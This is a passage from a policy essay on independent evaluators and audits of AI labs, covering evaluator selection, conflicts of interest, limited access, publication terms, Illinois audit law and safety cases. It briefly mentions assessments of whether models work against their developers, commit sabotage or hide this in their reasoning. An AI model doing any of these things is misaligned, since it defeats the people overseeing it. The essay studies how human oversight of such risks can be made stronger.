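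| **Can the evaluator stop a project?** | Not under the announced terms | Not under the announced terms | Not under the announced terms, though it can go to the committee |

A company that selects its own evaluator can get a reassuring answer even if every candidate is honest. Suppose four evaluators would put a risk at 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%. A company that picks the first hears 2%, although the average is about 9%. Anthropic and OpenAI do not seem to have looked for the most lenient evaluators, since both chose METR, which had already investigated the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls OpenAI's partners credible.

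Money can also compromise an evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. But Anthropic pays one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two companies already run a joint business group. Accenture is too large to depend on one partner, but it could still lose business over a harsh report. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

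OpenAI's terms fall short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The pilot was due to begin in early December and last six weeks. Transluce can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides whether to allow it, and Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

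According to Boise State Public Radio, none of OpenAI's evaluators can read its staff's internal messages. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before talking substantively with any employee the company has not approved in advance. These limits matter especially for detecting bluffing, because a gap between what leaders tell the public and what they privately think is most likely to show up in messages to colleagues.

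Bad news may still reach the public. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, allow OpenAI to remove confidential information but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, so readers would at least know that evidence was missing.

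A leader can explain away a published finding instead of changing her mind, but this would be harder if she had made a prediction beforehand. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to work against their developers, that tough tests do not provoke such behaviour, that it has not happened during internal use, and that a model's reasoning would reveal it. Before each report, OpenAI's leaders could privately record how likely they think each claim is to hold up.

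The evaluators also cannot halt a release, although Transluce's full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which OpenAI said in 2024 could delay a model's release over safety concerns. Giving the evaluators that power would make their findings harder to ignore. But it would also make them another audience the company has to persuade, like the official who issues the founder's permit, and so give the company more reason to limit what they saw.

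A leader who believes her evaluators' grim findings may still release her model because she thinks another company has already created the danger. Anthropic once promised to hold back potentially unsafe models. Under *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, it no longer promises this if another company has released such a model first.

### Audits and safety cases

Anthropic and OpenAI can end their voluntary schemes, but Illinois will require large AI developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. A company will not be able to drop the audits when the results become embarrassing. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a similar federal requirement to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator.

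How the Illinois audits work will determine whether they correct anybody's beliefs. If companies choose and pay their auditors, the selection problem remains. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own safety plan will not learn whether the plan is good enough. A yearly audit will come too late for many decisions, since the leading companies release new models every few months. Requiring an audit also does not by itself give the auditor power to stop a release.

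Before acting, a company can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case can stop a project if the company has agreed not to proceed without a convincing one, but someone other than its author has to decide whether it is convincing.

Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage is close to a safety case. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version and published a summary of Anthropic's argument and an account of what the public version left out. OpenAI also writes safety cases, and Transluce may read some of them.

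Writing down a case lets critics examine it, but may also make its author more confident, as preparing a case seems to have done for the debaters. The author could record her estimate before she starts and end the document with a list of its weaknesses. The company could also randomly assign one team to argue that the model is safe and another to argue that it is not. Someone who wrote neither case should then make the decision, because the debaters' beliefs barely converged after an hour of argument.
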